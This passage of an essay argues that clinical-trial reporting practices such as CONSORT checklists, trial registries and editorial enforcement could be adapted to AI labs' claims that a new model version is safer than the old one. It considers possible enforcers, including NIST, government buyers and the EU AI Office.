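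Any checklist can become a box-ticking exercise. A lab might write "the grader was blinded" even though the new version's distinctive formatting identified it. Software can't catch every evasion. For most tests, Reed and colleagues had two people judge each criterion separately and then met to settle disagreements, because the decisions were partly subjective. A checklist might also push labs towards tests that are easy to report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score. A lab should therefore be free to label red-teaming as exploratory and leave blank the items that don't apply, as long as it doesn't present the results as a measured improvement.

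The most fundamental objection is that AI models change every month, so trial methods don't suit them as they do drugs, which stay the same for decades. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* raises a similar objection to CONSORT-AI and its companion for protocols, both of which assume that the treatment stays fixed during the trial.

But medicine has already had to loosen that assumption. RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments that began in March 2020, added and dropped treatments as evidence came in but kept deaths within 28 days as its main outcome. A lab can likewise keep the same endpoints and graders while its models change. Frequent releases strengthen the case for a fixed format because readers have less time to interpret each new card.

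But this reply has limits. A lab may withdraw the old version before anyone can repeat the comparison, and a fixed set of prompts becomes too easy as models improve. When a new version can do something dangerous that the old one couldn't, such as break into a well-defended network, the old version's failure rate isn't a useful baseline. The lab then has to show that the new version is acceptably safe without relying on the comparison.

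### Did CONSORT improve trial reports?

A Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, although the difference was statistically significant on only five. The clearest gap was in how many reports adequately explained how the researchers hid the next assignment from the people recruiting patients: 45% in endorsing journals, compared with 22% elsewhere.

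Journals that endorse CONSORT may be better in other ways, and few of the evaluations adjusted for this. Endorsement also achieves little by itself, since more than half of the reports in endorsing journals still lacked an adequate explanation. The COMPare audit found the same weakness in five journals that endorsed CONSORT.

A study of trial abstracts suggests that reporting checklists work better when editors enforce them. Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts in high impact medical journals*, followed five leading journals before and after the CONSORT group published a short checklist for abstracts in 2008. At the two journals whose editors actively enforced the checklist, abstracts came to include an average of 5.4 of nine items, 53% more than the earlier trend predicted. At the other three, the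 checklist had no clear effect. Five journals are a small sample, but the design accounts for trends that were already under way, which a simple comparison between journals can't do.

Registration also depended on who required it. Leading medical editors announced that they would reject trials not listed in a public registry by September 2005. According to Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73% between May and October of that year, from 13,153 to 22,714.

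A 2007 US law on reporting trial results had a weaker effect where nobody enforced it. The law requires sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing, and sponsors who don't can be fined more than $10,000 a day. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had met the deadline for 41% of 4,209 trials and had posted results, on time or late, for 64%. Regulators had not yet fined anyone.

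Journals can also require data sharing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research in which journals that did so published more reproducible results. A lab could do the equivalent by publishing each model version's result on every prompt, with dangerous text removed.

### Who could enforce a standard for labs?

Labs publish their own system cards, so no editor can reject an incomplete one. Large customers have some of an editor's power because labs want their business. NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. A government buyer could ignore any claim of improved safety that lacked the first eight items, and so could banks and hospitals. People who use a chatbot at home can't negotiate,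 but they would benefit if labs wrote one report for everyone.

NIST could also help with sealed prompts. In July 2026 it launched a testing programme in which developers can't see the test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that process images as well as text. Extending it to version comparisons would mean running the old and new versions on the same sealed prompts and replacing the prompts before labs could infer their contents.

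The registry needs a host that no lab controls. A US government library runs ClinicalTrials.gov, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would be a plausible equivalent, since its members already work together on testing methods. The registry would be simple to build because it only has to store plans, date them and prevent unrecorded changes. For the most prominent releases, researchers could check the plans against the published results, as the COMPare team did for trials. Software like that of Reuel and colleagues could flag missing details in the rest. Journalists could ask for both versions' failure rates before repeating that a model is "twice as safe".

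Independent graders are harder to arrange because they need access that only the lab can give. They should at least report who paid them, how long they had, which version they tested and whether the lab could stop them from publishing.

The EU's AI Office is in the strongest position to start requiring these standards. It has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and a lab that relies on the "similarly safe" exemption is using a version comparison to ask to be excused from a duty. The office could require the first eight items and a margin fixed in advance before it accepts such a claim, and press the lab to publish them.
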